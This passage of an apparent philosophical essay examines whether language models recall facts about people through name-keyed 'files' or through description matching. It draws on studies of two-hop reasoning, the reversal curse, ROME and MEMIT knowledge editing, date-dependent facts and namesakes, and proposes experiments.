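|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, changing the song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, changing the relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Larger models do better on the first hop but not on the second. In the smallest model, 46% of prompts passed both the song test and the second-hop test, against 25% by chance. But the two separate pass rates multiply to about the same figure (0.71 × 0.64 = 45%), so a prompt that passes one test seems no more likely to pass the other. Results also vary widely by type of question. For questions about the founder of the university a person attended, the second-hop test succeeded more than 80% of the time in all three models.

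The score measures how strongly the vector favours the start of a name, which other people may share. This weakness matters more here than it did for Yang and colleagues, because a vector could favour "Stevie" without giving access to any facts about him, and an entity key need not favour the name at all.

### Too late to be used

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, read the bridge entity in words instead, using Patchscopes. One query was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon. They discarded queries that a model could still answer when the song or its relation to the performer was left out, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". Across six models, they could read the bridge entity from the last token of the description in 41% to 78% of cases. In the 40-layer version of LLaMA 2, when the model answered correctly, the bridge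 entity first appeared there around layer 8 on average, and the final answer appeared at the end of the prompt around layer 17. The description seems to lead first to the individual and then to the fact about him, which is the order that file retrieval requires.

Biran and colleagues collected two-step questions, such as "Who is the wife of the performer of 'Imagine'?", that a model failed to answer even though it could name the performer and could name Lennon's wife. They suspected that the model identifies Lennon so late that the remaining layers no longer hold the fact it needs. To test this, they saved a vector from a later layer, ran the same prompt again and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer, so that the model could use its lower layers again. This "back-patching" produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

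Those figures count a failure as repaired if any pair of layers worked, so a rule that chose the layers in advance would repair fewer. The bridge entity appearing late also doesn't explain every failure. In LLaMA 3 8B it appeared at layer 11.9 on average in failures and 8.9 in successes, but in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier in failures.

Even so, the repairs are hard to explain with the simplest kind of description matching. If "performed 'Imagine'" could match Lennon's stored properties directly, there would be no reason for the same information to work better after a second pass. The improvement makes sense if the lower layers look up facts about an individual and the model works out who is being described only after those layers have run. A descriptivist can answer that the repaired vector may hold a fuller bundle of Lennon's properties, which the lower layers then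 match. Back-patching moves the whole vector, so it cannot show whether the lower layers are using such a bundle or a key that identifies Lennon.

In longer chains, the bridge entities don't always become readable before the final answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied questions with up to four hops in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. For four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the end of the prompt at layer 4.2 on average, and the first bridge entity became readable at the subject later, at layer 5.6. They did not find this reversal with two hops. They propose that early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, including ones from later hops, and that attention then selects among them.

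This looks more like association than like opening one file after another. Some of the early answers may be little more than guesses from the question's wording, since the researchers selected questions the model answered correctly without excluding those it could have guessed. Disturbing the early states at the end of the prompt hurt GPT-J's answers more than disturbing the subject did. Llama 3, the stronger model, depended much more on the subject. A model may therefore fall back on such associations when it cannot complete the steps.

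### Facts that the model never saw together

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, 2024) tested how often models manage two hops when no shortcut is available. They kept only questions whose starting point and answer never appeared together in any of the roughly 4.8 billion documents they searched, and excluded answers that a model could guess from part of the question. GPT-4o, one of the best models of that year, correctly answered 7.6% of the remaining questions for which it could recall both facts, and 92.8% when it could write out the intermediate step. Without the precautions against shortcuts, models scored about three times as high on comparable questions.

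The overall figure is low mostly because the bridge entity is a year in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions, as in "the year Scarlett Johansson was born", and GPT-4o succeeded on only 5.7% of these. It succeeded on 84.5% of the questions where the bridge entity was a country, so some descriptions work nearly as well as names. The researchers suggest that this is because models see facts about countries together, or already combined, more often in training. None of the bridge entities was a person, which is the case that matters most for file retrieval.

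In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) controlled the training by inventing the facts. They taught four models, including GPT-4o, statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" in separate documents. The models learned each fact and could combine them if they wrote out the intermediate step. When asked to answer directly where Russ's spouse was born, they did no better than chance, even though the training included hundreds of worked examples about other couples.

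The researchers then tried to rule out the possibility that the models failed because facts were stored in the wrong layers. If a model stores Hay's birthplace in a layer below the one where it identifies Hay, it can't retrieve the birthplace afterward. But random placement would put the two facts in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should be near 50%. The models still failed when the researchers trained the first fact into lower layers and the second into higher ones.

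Balesni and colleagues suspect a mismatch between learning a name as an output and learning it as an input. Learning that Russ's spouse is Hay teaches the model to produce "Hay", while learning Hay's birthplace teaches it what to do when "Hay" is in the input. In Strawson's picture, the card on Russ would refer to the card on Hay. Here the card on Russ seems to hold only the word "Hay", and the model gets to Hay's card once it has written that word and read it back. If so, the name itself triggers the lookup, rather than an internal reference to the person.

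Other results from the same study limit this conclusion. The models had some success when both facts appeared in one training document, perhaps because they could then predict Showing directly from Russ. They also had some success when only the first fact was invented. After learning that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, Llama 3 8B could sometimes say who created her favourite language. Across 63 kinds of question it got about 20% right. It knew the real second facts only about 65% of the time, so its score was nearly a third of what its knowledge allowed. A description can evidently lead the model to facts it learned in its original training. Balesni and colleagues leave open why it can't do the same for newly learned facts.

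Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer part of an answer in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained a small transformer from scratch on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 made-up entities. The training data included every fact on its own, but its two-hop questions used only 95% of them. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions whose second fact came from this 95%, even if the first did not. Its accuracy stayed near chance when the second fact came from the other 5%.

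Zhang and colleagues also swapped the states that represented a bridge entity. When two different facts led to the same entity, they replaced the layer 5 state from one fact with the state from the other. Early in training, this made the model answer incorrectly, but later the model still answered correctly, because different descriptions of the entity had come to produce interchangeable states. An entity key should behave much like this, although two states would also be interchangeable if they contained the same attributes.

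Given E's own token, the model could produce all of E's facts, but from the state in layer 5 it could produce only those that had appeared as a second hop in training. Zhang and colleagues compared this state with the one that E's token produces in the first layer. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was about zero. They then trained a version of the network that passes its vectors through the same layers twice. The similarity rose to 0.81, and accuracy on the questions that had failed rose to 97% when only the second fact came from the 5% and to 84% when both did. In this small model, a description gave the same access to facts as a name only once it led to a state like the one the name produces.

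### From a description to a name

"The singer of 'Superstition'" still contains the name of a song, so the first step is an ordinary lookup. Cárdenas Piepereit avoided this by describing everyday objects without naming anything. The study covers 200 concrete nouns and three small models (Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini). The nouns refer to kinds of things rather than individuals, so the results are only indirect evidence about file retrieval.

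The first hypothesis was that a model's state after reading a description predicts the object's name. Each description ended with the words "This object is called", and Cárdenas Piepereit compared the state at "called" with the states produced by the right name and ten similar control names. A score of 1 means the right name always came closest, and chance is 0.27. The models scored between 0.73 and 0.91 at the best layers. Patching also supported the hypothesis for every model and every type of description, but results from Patchscopes were close to chance.

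The details of the patching weaken the case that the model converts the description into a key early on. The largest effects came from copying the states at every token of the description, which comes close to copying the description itself. When Cárdenas Piepereit copied only the state at "called" from halfway up the network, the name became at most slightly more likely than after a patch from an unrelated description. The same patch from three quarters of the way up roughly doubled the name's probability in two models and multiplied it by about 70 in Phi-3-mini, compared with a patch from the description of a similar object. But by that depth, the model may just be preparing to output the name.

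The second hypothesis concerned objects that a model could not name from the description, although it could pick the right description from four when given the name. There were 65 such objects for Qwen2, 33 for SmolLM2 and 39 for Phi-3. Cárdenas Piepereit predicted that the model's states for a description and its paraphrase would match as well for these objects as for comparable ones that it could name. They did for Phi-3. The match was worse for SmolLM2 (0.78 against 0.93 on a similar scale), but this difference did not hold up in further checks. There were too few comparable pairs to test the prediction for Qwen2.

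When the model failed to name an object from its description, patches from that description still raised the probability of the right name, though less than for objects it did name. So a missing name does not show that the description had no effect. These objects are also a small example of one-way access, since the model could match the name to the description but could not produce the name from the description. Choosing among four descriptions is easier than producing a word, however, so the tasks may explain part of the difference.

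### The reversal curse

The best-known case of one-way access comes from Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*. They invented celebrities and trained models on short statements about them, with 30 facts in each group and 30 paraphrases of every fact. In one group the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In another the description always came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They then questioned the models in both directions. The largest version of GPT-3 gave these shares of correct answers:

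| Order in training | Same order in the question | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the facts in training put the name first, the description made the right name no more probable than a random name from the same data. Larger models did no better, and including other facts in both orders didn't help. But a model that reads "A is B" in its prompt can usually work out "B is A", so the difficulty is with facts stored in the weights.

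Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent from one of those correct pairs, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training text.

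The training objective explains much of the effect, because a standard model learns only to predict each token from the ones before it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different objective, scored about 80% on the reversal from description to name, while Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. They explain that more text alone does not remove the problem, because most facts are rare however large the collection is.

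By 2026 the reversal curse no longer limited all language models, but ordinary left-to-right training still caused it when facts appeared in only one order. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) studies models that learn to fill in hidden words, and *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes a remedy for left-to-right models.

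A model that answers in both directions might still store the fact twice. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) used four sets of reversal tests to compare training methods that overcome the reversal curse. The methods worked only if training explicitly required the model to predict the entity it would later have to name. The model's internal representations looked like separate entries for the two directions, with little sign of a single fact used for both. Goodman and Gray asked for evidence of this kind of duplication.

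### What one-way access supports

One-way recall seems to be good evidence for file retrieval. After training on text that puts the name first, a model can get from "Daphne Barrington" to her film but not from the film to her. If the model found subjects by how well they fit a description, the film should lead to her, because only her record would include it. The model instead behaves like a filing system arranged by name. A clerk who has the name can find the file and read out the film, but a clerk who has only the film would have to search every file.

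Berglund and colleagues also trained models on text that put the description first. Given "the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'", the model named Uriah Hawthorne 96.7% of the time, but given his name, it almost never recalled the description. One-way access therefore doesn't show that names are special, because a description also works as a key when it comes first in training. The results support the view that a model stores a fact under whatever came first in the text. Names usually come first in writing about well-known people, which may be why they so often work as keys.

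The test also requires the model to produce a name, but the question here is whether it can access facts about the person. A model might be able to recall facts about a film's director from a mention of the film without being able to name her. To check, a researcher could train a model on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and, separately, on "Daphne Barrington was born in Bergen", then ask where the director of the film was born. Description matching predicts the answer "Bergen" even if the model can't name her. Balesni and colleagues' results make success seem unlikely, because their models failed even when the facts were stated in the order needed to answer the question.

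A descriptivist can also reply that a name can have a descriptive meaning even if the model cannot get from the description to the name. Someone learning French may know that "écureuil" means a small tree-climbing rodent with a bushy tail, yet fail to recall the word when given that definition. The word still has that meaning for the learner. In the same way, "Daphne Barrington" could mean "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" for a model that can only go from the name to the description.

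This is right as a point about meaning. The reversal curse shows how a model finds stored information, but it doesn't settle what determines the name's reference. But accepting the reply means giving up the claim that any description that fits a subject can retrieve the facts about it. The experiments with invented facts are strong evidence against that claim for models with ordinary training.

A weaker version of description matching is still consistent with the evidence. In this version, the early layers turn a name into a set of properties, and all later processing depends on that set. Because the process runs from names to properties, we would expect one-way access. A description can also start the process if training has made it a cue, as happened with "the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'". The name also starts the search in file retrieval, but in this version later layers could not distinguish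 two subjects with the same set of properties. Neither the reversal curse nor the two-hop experiments test that difference.

Human recall is also partly one-way. Most people recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and Berglund and colleagues cite a series of studies that found backward recall harder for people. But they know of no human case as stark as their models' complete failure. Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can normally name her when asked who the first woman in space was.

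The closest human parallel is the tip-of-the-tongue state. Psychologists read people a definition and ask for the word. Sometimes a person is sure they know the word, and may even report part of it, but cannot produce it. The definition has led them to what they know about the thing but not to its name, so a person can open a mental file without its name, at least for a while. If people keep mental files and can usually open them from either a name or a description, then one-way access is evidence about how a particular system indexes what it stores, not a feature of files in general.

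## False facts, edited facts and shared names

One-way recall fits both accounts of how a name works. Their predictions differ more clearly when most of the stored facts about a subject are false, when someone edits those facts, when the facts hold only for certain years, or when two people have the same name.

### Gödel, Schmidt and the dominant source

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and that Kurt Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. Many people know nothing about Gödel except that he proved this theorem. If "Gödel" referred to whoever matched what they believe, they would be talking about Schmidt. Kripke judges that they are talking about Gödel and believe something false about him, because their use of the name goes back to him through a chain of speakers.

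Gareth Evans replied in 1973 that such a chain cannot fully explain what a name refers to, since names sometimes change bearers by accident. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island through a misunderstanding. Evans proposed that the causal link that matters is between an object and the information people associate with a name. A body of information is about its dominant source, which is roughly the object that gave rise to most of it, whether or not the information is true of that object. However, information that covers most of a person's life can outweigh a larger amount about one part of it. If an impostor had replaced Napoleon in 1814, historians' information would still be mainly about the earlier man, and their beliefs about Waterloo would be false of him. If the switch had taken place in 1793, the impostor would probably be the dominant source.

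Suppose a model's training text contains ten statements about a chemist called Elin Marsh. Two are true of her, and the other eight are false of her but true of her colleague Ruth Hale. Journalists might have interviewed Marsh and garbled her answers in a way that happened to match Hale's life. Or a biographer might have mistaken Hale's diaries for Marsh's, and everyone else copied the biography.

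| What settles whom the information is about | Garbled interviews | Mistaken diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit | Hale | Hale |
| Kripke's chain of use | Marsh | Marsh |
| Evans's dominant source | Marsh | Probably Hale |

The text is worded the same in both cases, so training from the same starting weights, with the examples in the same order, would produce exactly the same model. No neuron, feature or patching result could differ between the two cases. But if Evans is right, the model's information is about Marsh in one case and probably about Hale in the other.

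Rejecting Evans's view does not help. On Kripke's view, one would have to know whom people were naming when they began to use "Elin Marsh", and the weights don't contain that history. Even on the best-fit theory, one would need to know who actually did the things in the eight statements, which is a fact from outside the model. A real biography would often contain traces of its origin, such as a quotation from the diaries, and these would affect the weights. But each trace is another statement in the text, and it could be false too.

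The model's answers can still show whose facts its errors lead it to recall. Suppose the model also learned, under Hale's own name, that she married a botanist. If it matches descriptions, it should tend to name the botanist when asked about Elin Marsh's husband, because eight of the ten stored properties fit Hale. If it retrieves files, it should have no answer, or guess. Either result would show how the model finds facts, and both are compatible with every row of the table.

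### Editing one fact

Researchers can study false facts by writing them directly into a model's weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME changes a single matrix in one MLP layer.

Meng and colleagues call the list of neuron activations inside that layer a key, *k*. Multiplying it by the layer's output matrix, *W*, gives the value *v* that the layer adds to the residual stream. Such a key need not be an entity key. ROME has three steps:

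1. Record *k* at the last subject token after each of 50 short random texts, and take the average, *k*\*.
2. Search for a value *v*\* that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "[subject] is a" close to what they were, to limit what Meng and colleagues call "essence drift".
3. Change *W* so that *k*\* produces *v*\*, while disturbing the layer's response to other keys as little as possible.

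The new matrix is:

*Ŵ* = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

Here *C* summarises which keys are common in Wikipedia text. If we leave *C* out and give every key a length of 1, a key whose cosine similarity to *k*\* is 0 gets none of the change, and a key with a similarity of 0.3 gets 30% of it. An edit should therefore most affect other subjects whose keys are similar to *k*\*.

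Meng and colleagues scored the method on CounterFact, the collection that Geva and colleagues later used, which pairs each true fact with a false one for the editor to insert. For GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, the results were:

| Share of cases in which | Before the edit | After ROME |
|---|---|---|
| the model prefers the new answer | 22.2% | 100% |
| it still does when the prompt is reworded | 24.7% | 96.4% |
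| similar subjects keep their true answer | 78.1% | 75.4% |

None of the three scores measures whether an edit changes other facts about the same subject, which would help us tell file retrieval from description matching. One of Meng and colleagues' examples suggests that it can. After they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he worked with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a physicist. If the edit had changed one entry in a file, we would expect the model to describe Curie as a physician who discovered radium. It instead gave him a career that suits a physician, which fits description matching.

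Another score is higher when the edited model's text about the subject resembles reference texts about other subjects that really have the new property. It rose from 31.9 to 41.9 after ROME. The score is a reasonable measure of whether the edit carries over into the model's writing, but it cannot distinguish text about a Pierre Curie who changed profession from text about a generic physician under his name.

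### What happens to the subject's other facts

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested the neighbouring facts directly. An edit has ripple effects when other facts have to change with it. If Prince acquires a new brother, then that man's sibling is Prince, but Prince's mother remains the same. The researchers kept only edits that had worked, and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. The table shows ROME's average accuracy in GPT-2 across three sets of edits, with Prince as the example:

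| Kind of question after the edit | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that should stay the same | Prince's mother | 37.6% |
| Facts that follow logically | The new brother's sibling | 26.5% |
| Facts about the new answer | The profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9% |
| Facts that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% |

Two other editing methods, MEND and MEMIT, did about as badly on the facts that should stay the same (34.4% and 39.1%). So after a successful edit, GPT-2 usually got other facts about the same subject wrong, even though it had known them before.

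Accuracy was much higher with other names for the subject. When the researchers edited a fact under "Prince" and asked about "Prince Roger Nelson", accuracy was at least 86.8% in every setting. The two names end in different words, so an edit tied to the spelling of one would not carry over to the other. They apparently produce similar keys by the layer where the edit takes place. We would expect similar keys if both names open the same file, but also if they call up the same properties.

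A ROME edit changes one fact about a subject but, in one respect, leaves the subject the same. The layers below the edit compute the key *k*\*, and the edit doesn't alter them, so the same key selects the subject before and after, whatever the new fact is. This resembles a file, which is supposed to survive a change in its contents. But nobody has shown that *k*\* doesn't encode properties of the subject. It is computed several layers into the model, where the subject's vector already contains many attributes.

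The lost facts are also weak evidence. ROME replaces everything the layer adds at *k*\*, and it chooses the replacement only to produce the new answer and preserve the predictions after "is a". This is like replacing a whole page of a file to correct one line, so even a model with intact files could lose facts this way. Across 200 of ROME's failures on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, the model kept the old answer in 20.5%, declined to answer in 45% and gave a wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%. Wrong answers that were true of some other person would favour description matching, but Cohen and colleagues did not report whether any were.

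A more informative experiment would edit the model to give Pierre Curie several of Lister's properties (British, a surgeon, a pioneer of antiseptics), then ask who his wife was, a fact left unedited. If the answer is still Marie Curie, the name has more influence than the altered description, whereas Agnes Syme, Lister's wife, would mean the reverse. Because a series of large edits can damage recall regardless of their content, a control would insert the same number of properties taken from different people.

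### One key for every John Smith

Later work found that editing also becomes less reliable when several of the changed facts are about one subject. MEMIT extends ROME to insert thousands of facts at once. *MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) used it to insert 100 invented facts, either about 100 different people or all about "John Smith". Across four models, 99% to 100% of the edits worked when the subjects were different, but only 27% to 38% worked for John Smith. The success rate had already dropped sharply with two facts and was below 50% with ten.

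In sentences such as "John Smith's father is Bob", the name comes before the relation, so the vector at "Smith" cannot reflect which fact is being stated. All 100 facts therefore have the same key, which MEMIT would have to map to 100 different values. Dong and colleagues instead look for one value that works for all of a subject's facts, which raised the success rate for 100 facts to between 51% and 71%.

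A model uses the same key for every fact about a subject because of the order of the words. This would be true of any model of this type, including one that matches descriptions, so the key's resemblance to a file number doesn't show that the model retrieves files. Different people called John Smith also share a key if nothing before the name distinguishes them. An edit meant for a footballer of that name would then change the model's answers about a dentist with the same name. The key therefore belongs to a name in a context, and whether it also belongs to one individual depends on the information in that context.

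Knowledge-editing researchers still study these problems. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) warns that editors who change one relation before moving to a new subject may overlook damage to related facts. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) still uses Cohen and colleagues' tests, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) studies the same effects.

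### Where an edit works and where a fact is

Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit partly from causal tracing, and took the success of the edits as confirmation that the facts were stored there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they used causal tracing to measure how far the MLP states around a given layer could restore the correct answer. They then edited the fact at that layer and measured how far the probability of the new answer rose towards certainty.

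If edits work best where the fact is stored, ROME's success should rise with the tracing result. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and a task designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible. Across these tasks and several editing methods, tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation in success.

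Edits to layers 4 to 9, the range these editing methods use, succeeded even for many facts that tracing placed in other layers. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This fits the redundant paths that Hochman and colleagues found. It also means that if editing a layer changes the model's answer to say that Curie was a physician, this shows that the layer can control the answer but not that it held Curie's file.

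### A year in the prompt

Changing the prompt is often a better way to change an answer than changing the weights. Cohen and colleagues got their best results without changing the weights, by beginning the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. The stored facts stay the same, so the prompt must affect which of them the model uses or how much they influence the answer.

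Dates have a similar effect on true facts. Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and for Juventus in 2020. If a model has one file on him with dated entries, its vector at "Ronaldo" should be the same whichever year the prompt mentions, and the year should matter only when later layers select an entry. If the model builds a new description for each prompt, the vector should differ between the two years.

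Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" in four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They used only subjects for which a model answered correctly for at least two years that had different answers. Using attention knockout, they found that information about the year reaches the subject's tokens in the early to middle layers and, from the middle layers onwards, also reaches the final position directly.

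They then moved the vector at the last subject token from a prompt with one year into the same prompt with another year. Moving Ronaldo's 2010 vector into the 2020 prompt, for example, should make Real Madrid more likely and Juventus less likely, and they found this pattern across their data. Answers that were correct for neither year hardly changed. To check whether the vector carried only a general mark for "2010", they instead added the average difference between the two years for other subjects. This recovered at most 10% of the difference between the two answers, while the subject's own vector recovered between 24% and 38%, so most of the change is specific to the subject.

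The subject's vector had changed before the model reached the words "played for". The worked examples at the start of each prompt concerned other relations, so they did not indicate the question either. The year therefore seems to shift the vector towards the subject as he was at that time, not just towards an answer about his club. If so, the 2010 vector should also change the model's answers to other date-dependent questions about Ronaldo, but Niwa and colleagues tested one relation at a time.

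The final position's direct use of the year is closer to the picture of dated entries. The researchers recovered 37% to 49% of the difference by transferring only what attention brings from the year to the final position. When they also held the MLP layers at that position fixed, they recovered almost none of it. So attention first brings the year to the final position, and the MLP layers there then turn it into a preference for one answer.

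Both routes contributed on most prompts, and their effects roughly added up. How much each contributed depended on the relation. For political and other offices, 64% to 75% of the combined effect came through the subject's vector, compared with 20% to 46% for sports teams.

These results rule out a strict version of the file account, in which the vector at the name is the same for every year. The model could still keep a lasting file in its weights and copy different entries from it into the vector, which would fit Beckmann's suggestion that active features resemble the beliefs a person has in mind. The results also leave open what happens when the year follows the name, since the model would then have to select the entry after "Ronaldo". Niwa and colleagues put the year first because the alternatives sounded unnatural in English.

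Researchers could also use dates to look for the term *k* that might remain after removing every attribute from a subject's vector. The part of Ronaldo's vector that stays constant from 2010 to 2020 cannot include his club, because he changed clubs in that period. It would still include permanent facts, such as his birth in Madeira, so a researcher would have to remove those separately. If the model could still use the remainder to recall his club when the prompt supplied a year, the remainder would be functioning as an entity key.

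### Two people called Michael Jordan

A shared name is harder for a model to handle than a change of year because even the permanent facts differ. Michael Jordan the basketball player studied at the University of North Carolina. Michael I. Jordan, who works on machine learning and statistics, got his first degree from Louisiana State University. Writers often leave out the initial, so a model has to rely on the context to tell the two men apart.

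If the model has a separate key for each person, a mention of machine learning should select the researcher's key and make everything stored under it available, including a university that the context does not suggest. If the model has one bundle of properties for the shared name, the same mention should strengthen "statistics" and weaken "basketball", but it should not particularly favor Louisiana over North Carolina. The model might then describe a statistician who went to North Carolina.

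Models do produce such mixtures. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies (2024)* collected 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, each shared by 4.6 people on average, and showed that prompts can lead models to write biographies in which the individual claims are true but describe different people. We would expect this from a single bundle, but a model with two good files might also draw on both when a prompt gives only a name, because the name doesn't indicate which file to open.

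A model might also mistakenly keep one file for both men, as people sometimes do. Far more text concerns the player, so he would probably be the file's dominant source. Evans's theory then has the odd consequence that every statement in the file about the researcher would count as an error about the player. The name "Jordan" in a particular answer could still refer to the researcher if its use in that conversation goes back to him.

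The most direct evidence from inside models comes from Sakata and colleagues, who grouped the internal vectors for mentions of named entities in five models. They measured how well the groups separated different entities and how well they kept mentions of the same entity together. The scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect. Much of the information about the entity lay in a few directions in the early layers.

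A model that separates mentions this well is not giving everyone who shares a name the same vector. But the two Jordans normally appear in texts about different subjects, so a vector that had only absorbed "sport" or "statistics" from the surrounding words would also separate them. Good grouping could therefore come from two keys or from one bundle that the context reweights.

An older experiment tested how well context can identify a character without a name. Bruera and Herbelot (2021), in *Novel Aficionados and Doppelgängers*, split 59 novels in half, built a vector for each character in each half from the words around the character's mentions, and tried to match each character's two vectors. Despite the title, no characters shared a name, because each had a unique label. Every type of model they tried, from simple word counts to BERT, matched common nouns more accurately than characters.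 People in one novel do similar things in the same places, so their contexts are harder to tell apart. Two statisticians called Michael Jordan would be hard to distinguish by context for the same reason, whereas a basketball player and a statistician would be easy.

In the philosophy paper *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) accepts that a chain of use can connect a name to its bearer, but argues that this does not explain how a model selects the right information in context. Rhee proposes that a name has several "referential profiles", which are structured sets of descriptions, inferences and habits of correction. "Paris" can activate one profile for the capital of France, another for the city of the Louvre, and another for Paris, Texas. The first two profiles describe the same city, but the third describes a different one. An account of file retrieval must distinguish between switching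 to different information about the same individual and switching to a different individual, and Rhee's profile selection does not separate the two.

That difference suggests the missing experiment, which would use invented people because a model may have learned from ordinary text that statisticians tend to have studied at certain universities. Suppose a researcher trains a model on many pairs of namesakes, assigning their attributes at random. One Owen Tarrant is a glassblower who was born in Bergen, keeps bees and married a pilot. The other is a notary who was born in Porto, plays the cello and married a judge. Each attribute appears in a separate document with just enough context to show which namesake it concerns.

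The researcher would then introduce one of them by a single attribute, as in "Owen Tarrant, the beekeeper", and ask for his other attributes. Correct answers would show that the model has connected the facts, but it could do that through a description such as "the beekeeper called Owen Tarrant". The researcher would next compare the vectors at "Tarrant" in prompts that introduce the glassblower by his trade, his bees or his wife. These prompts would have to put the attribute before the name, as in "The beekeeper Owen Tarrant". If the model has a key for him, the three vectors should be interchangeable in patching experiments and remain so after the researcher removes the directions for the attributes.

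Finally, the researcher would move the vector in small steps from the glassblower's to the notary's and record the answers about birthplace, hobby and spouse at each step. If the vectors are two keys, the answers should tend to change together. If they are one reweighted bundle, the answers should change at different points and in between describe men who match neither biography, such as a cellist from Bergen who married a pilot. A network can also switch abruptly between two stable bundles, so a joint change would support keys only if the vectors had also passed the test with the attributes removed. For comparison, the same procedure on one man at two dates should change his job but not his birthplace.
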